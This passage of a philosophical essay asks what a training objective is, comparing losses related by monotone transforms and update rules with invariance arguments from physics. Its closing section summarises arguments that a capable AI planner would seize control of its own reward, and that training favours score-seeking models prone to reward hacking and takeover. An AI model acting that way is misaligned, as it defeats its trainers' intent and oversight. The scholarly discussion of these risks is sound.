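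Changing one developer's tokenizer is like multiplying one person's utilities by a constant in a sum over several people. Each person's preferences stay the same, but the comparison between people changes. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this problem if everyone used the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared data set.

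### Is the objective the whole class?

The test classifies claims, but it does not settle what the objective itself is. One answer is that the objective is the whole equivalence class, and its members differ only in notation. One argument for this view is that we cannot distinguish L from e^L by observing the path of gradient flow, just as we cannot distinguish two ordinal utility functions that rank options the same way by observing choices between sure options.

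Philosophers of physics use similar reasoning to discard redundant structure. Adding the same constant velocity to every object in Newton's mechanics leaves all relative motions unchanged, so most of these philosophers conclude that absolute velocity does not exist. In *Symmetry* (1952), the mathematician Hermann Weyl equated objectivity with invariance under automorphisms, and the philosopher Robert Nozick developed a related view in *Invariances* (2001). Suppes connects invariance to measurement in *Measurement Problems of Theory and Application*. In special relativity, one can prove that Lorentz transformations relate the measurements of observers in uniform motion by assuming only that they agree on the relativistic length of inertial segments.

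But invariance may not settle what is real. Falmagne and Narens (1983) call it an "ill-understood but important and useful concept". In *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* (2017), Møller-Nielsen argues that a symmetry gives us a reason to look for what the related descriptions have in common, but doesn't entitle us to treat them as equivalent before we have found it. Objectives related by an increasing transformation have their ranking of parameter settings in common, so one can state the objective as that ranking and drop the numbers. Or one can keep the numbers and stipulate that functions related by a permitted f count as the same, an approach Dewar defends for physics in *Sophistication about Symmetries* (2019). Keeping the numbers is more convenient here, because a ranking alone doesn't rule out functions such as (L − 1)³, on which the flow stalls.

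A stronger objection is that the path and the ranking define different classes. The two-basin losses have identical paths but rank their minima differently. If two objectives with the same path were the same objective, the relative depth of separate basins would be only a matter of notation, which anyone looking for the lowest loss would reject. Belot similarly objects in *Symmetry and Equivalence* (2013) that some transformations that preserve the solutions of a physical theory relate plainly different situations. The whole-class answer is therefore more plausible if the class consists of losses with the same ranking.

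### Is it the particular function?

Practical training gives a reason to identify the objective with one particular formula. At a fixed learning rate, a step on perplexity is at first thousands of times longer than a step on cross-entropy, and it can lead to very different parameters. Noise also carries parameters over some barriers more easily under one formula than under another. If a loss L and its monotone transform f(L) produce different models, it seems wrong to call the difference notational.

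Under gradient descent, monotonically transforming the loss has the same effect as changing the learning-rate schedule, so training depends on the combination of the two. This combination matters when steps are finite, but that doesn't identify a unique loss function.

Engineers choose the loss to specify what they want and the learning rate to get there safely, but using this difference to separate the two makes the objective depend on engineers' intentions. An engineer who trains on cross-entropy because its gradients behave well, and who would accept perplexity as a measure of success, intends only the ranking that both measures give. Identifying the objective with a particular function also draws too many distinctions, since adding a constant to the loss gives a different function but changes nothing under any of the update rules considered here.

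### Is it a class for each update rule?

The third possibility is to define the class relative to an update rule. Two losses then count as the same objective if the rule takes the same steps on both from every starting point. The class includes all strictly increasing transformations for ranking-based methods, all positive affine transformations for Adam with ε = 0, and only the addition of a constant for gradient descent. Similarly, expected-utility theory fixes utility up to an affine transformation only relative to a form of representation.

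Of these answers, this one is the best for predicting what training will do. It can't overstate how much of the loss is arbitrary, because the update rule determines that. Oddly, though, it implies that switching from gradient descent to Adam changes the objective even if the loss stays the same.

Adam's class is also too broad to match the usual meaning of "objective". It contains both ½(x² + 4y²) and ½(x² + y²), which rank parameter settings differently. Under the first, (1, 0) has a loss of 0.5 and (0, 0.8) has a loss of 1.28. Under the second, the losses are 0.5 and 0.32, which reverses the order. The class for an update rule describes how the parameters move, but it may not determine which settings are better. A designer who wants to compare finished models, including models from other optimizers, needs that ranking.

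### Is there a goal at all?

Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained model must have the training objective as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he considers an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. The button triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The agent was probably representing the trash and the can as it acted, not the button, so training strengthens a tendency to put trash away. On this view, reward shapes the agent, but the agent need not come to have reward as its goal. The same reasoning applies to a loss, which would be only a source of updates.

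The mathematics of training gives some support to this view. Only the updates change the parameters, and some update rules don't follow the gradient of any loss. For instance, the constant-speed gradient flow on ½(x² + 4y²) isn't the ordinary gradient flow of any function.

Turner's critics have two main replies. The first is that an agent does use reward as a target if it plans by predicting its future reward and choosing the action with the highest prediction. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable planner of this kind would try to take control of the reward itself. The second is that training selects for models that pursue a high score. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argues that training on many varied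 tasks favours models that work out what gets a high score and do that. Where the score departs from what the trainers wanted, such a model scores higher than an honest one. Recent experience gives this some support. According to 机器之心, Kaplan reports that intensive training on flawed reinforcement-learning tasks increases "score-seeking", and that flawed tasks played a part in some recent incidents.

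Turner and his critics are arguing about the goals of the finished model, whereas the other three answers concern the procedure that produced it. A loss could define a ranking for the procedure even if the model ends up pursuing something else. But the equivalence of L and f(L) does limit which goals the model could acquire. Under exact gradient flow, runs on cross-entropy and perplexity that stop at the same point produce identical parameters, so the resulting models have the same goals, if they have any. Neither model could have learned to care about cross-entropy rather than perplexity from the choice of formula alone. Both could still have learned to prefer whatever the two formulas rank higher, but the invariance doesn't establish whether they did.
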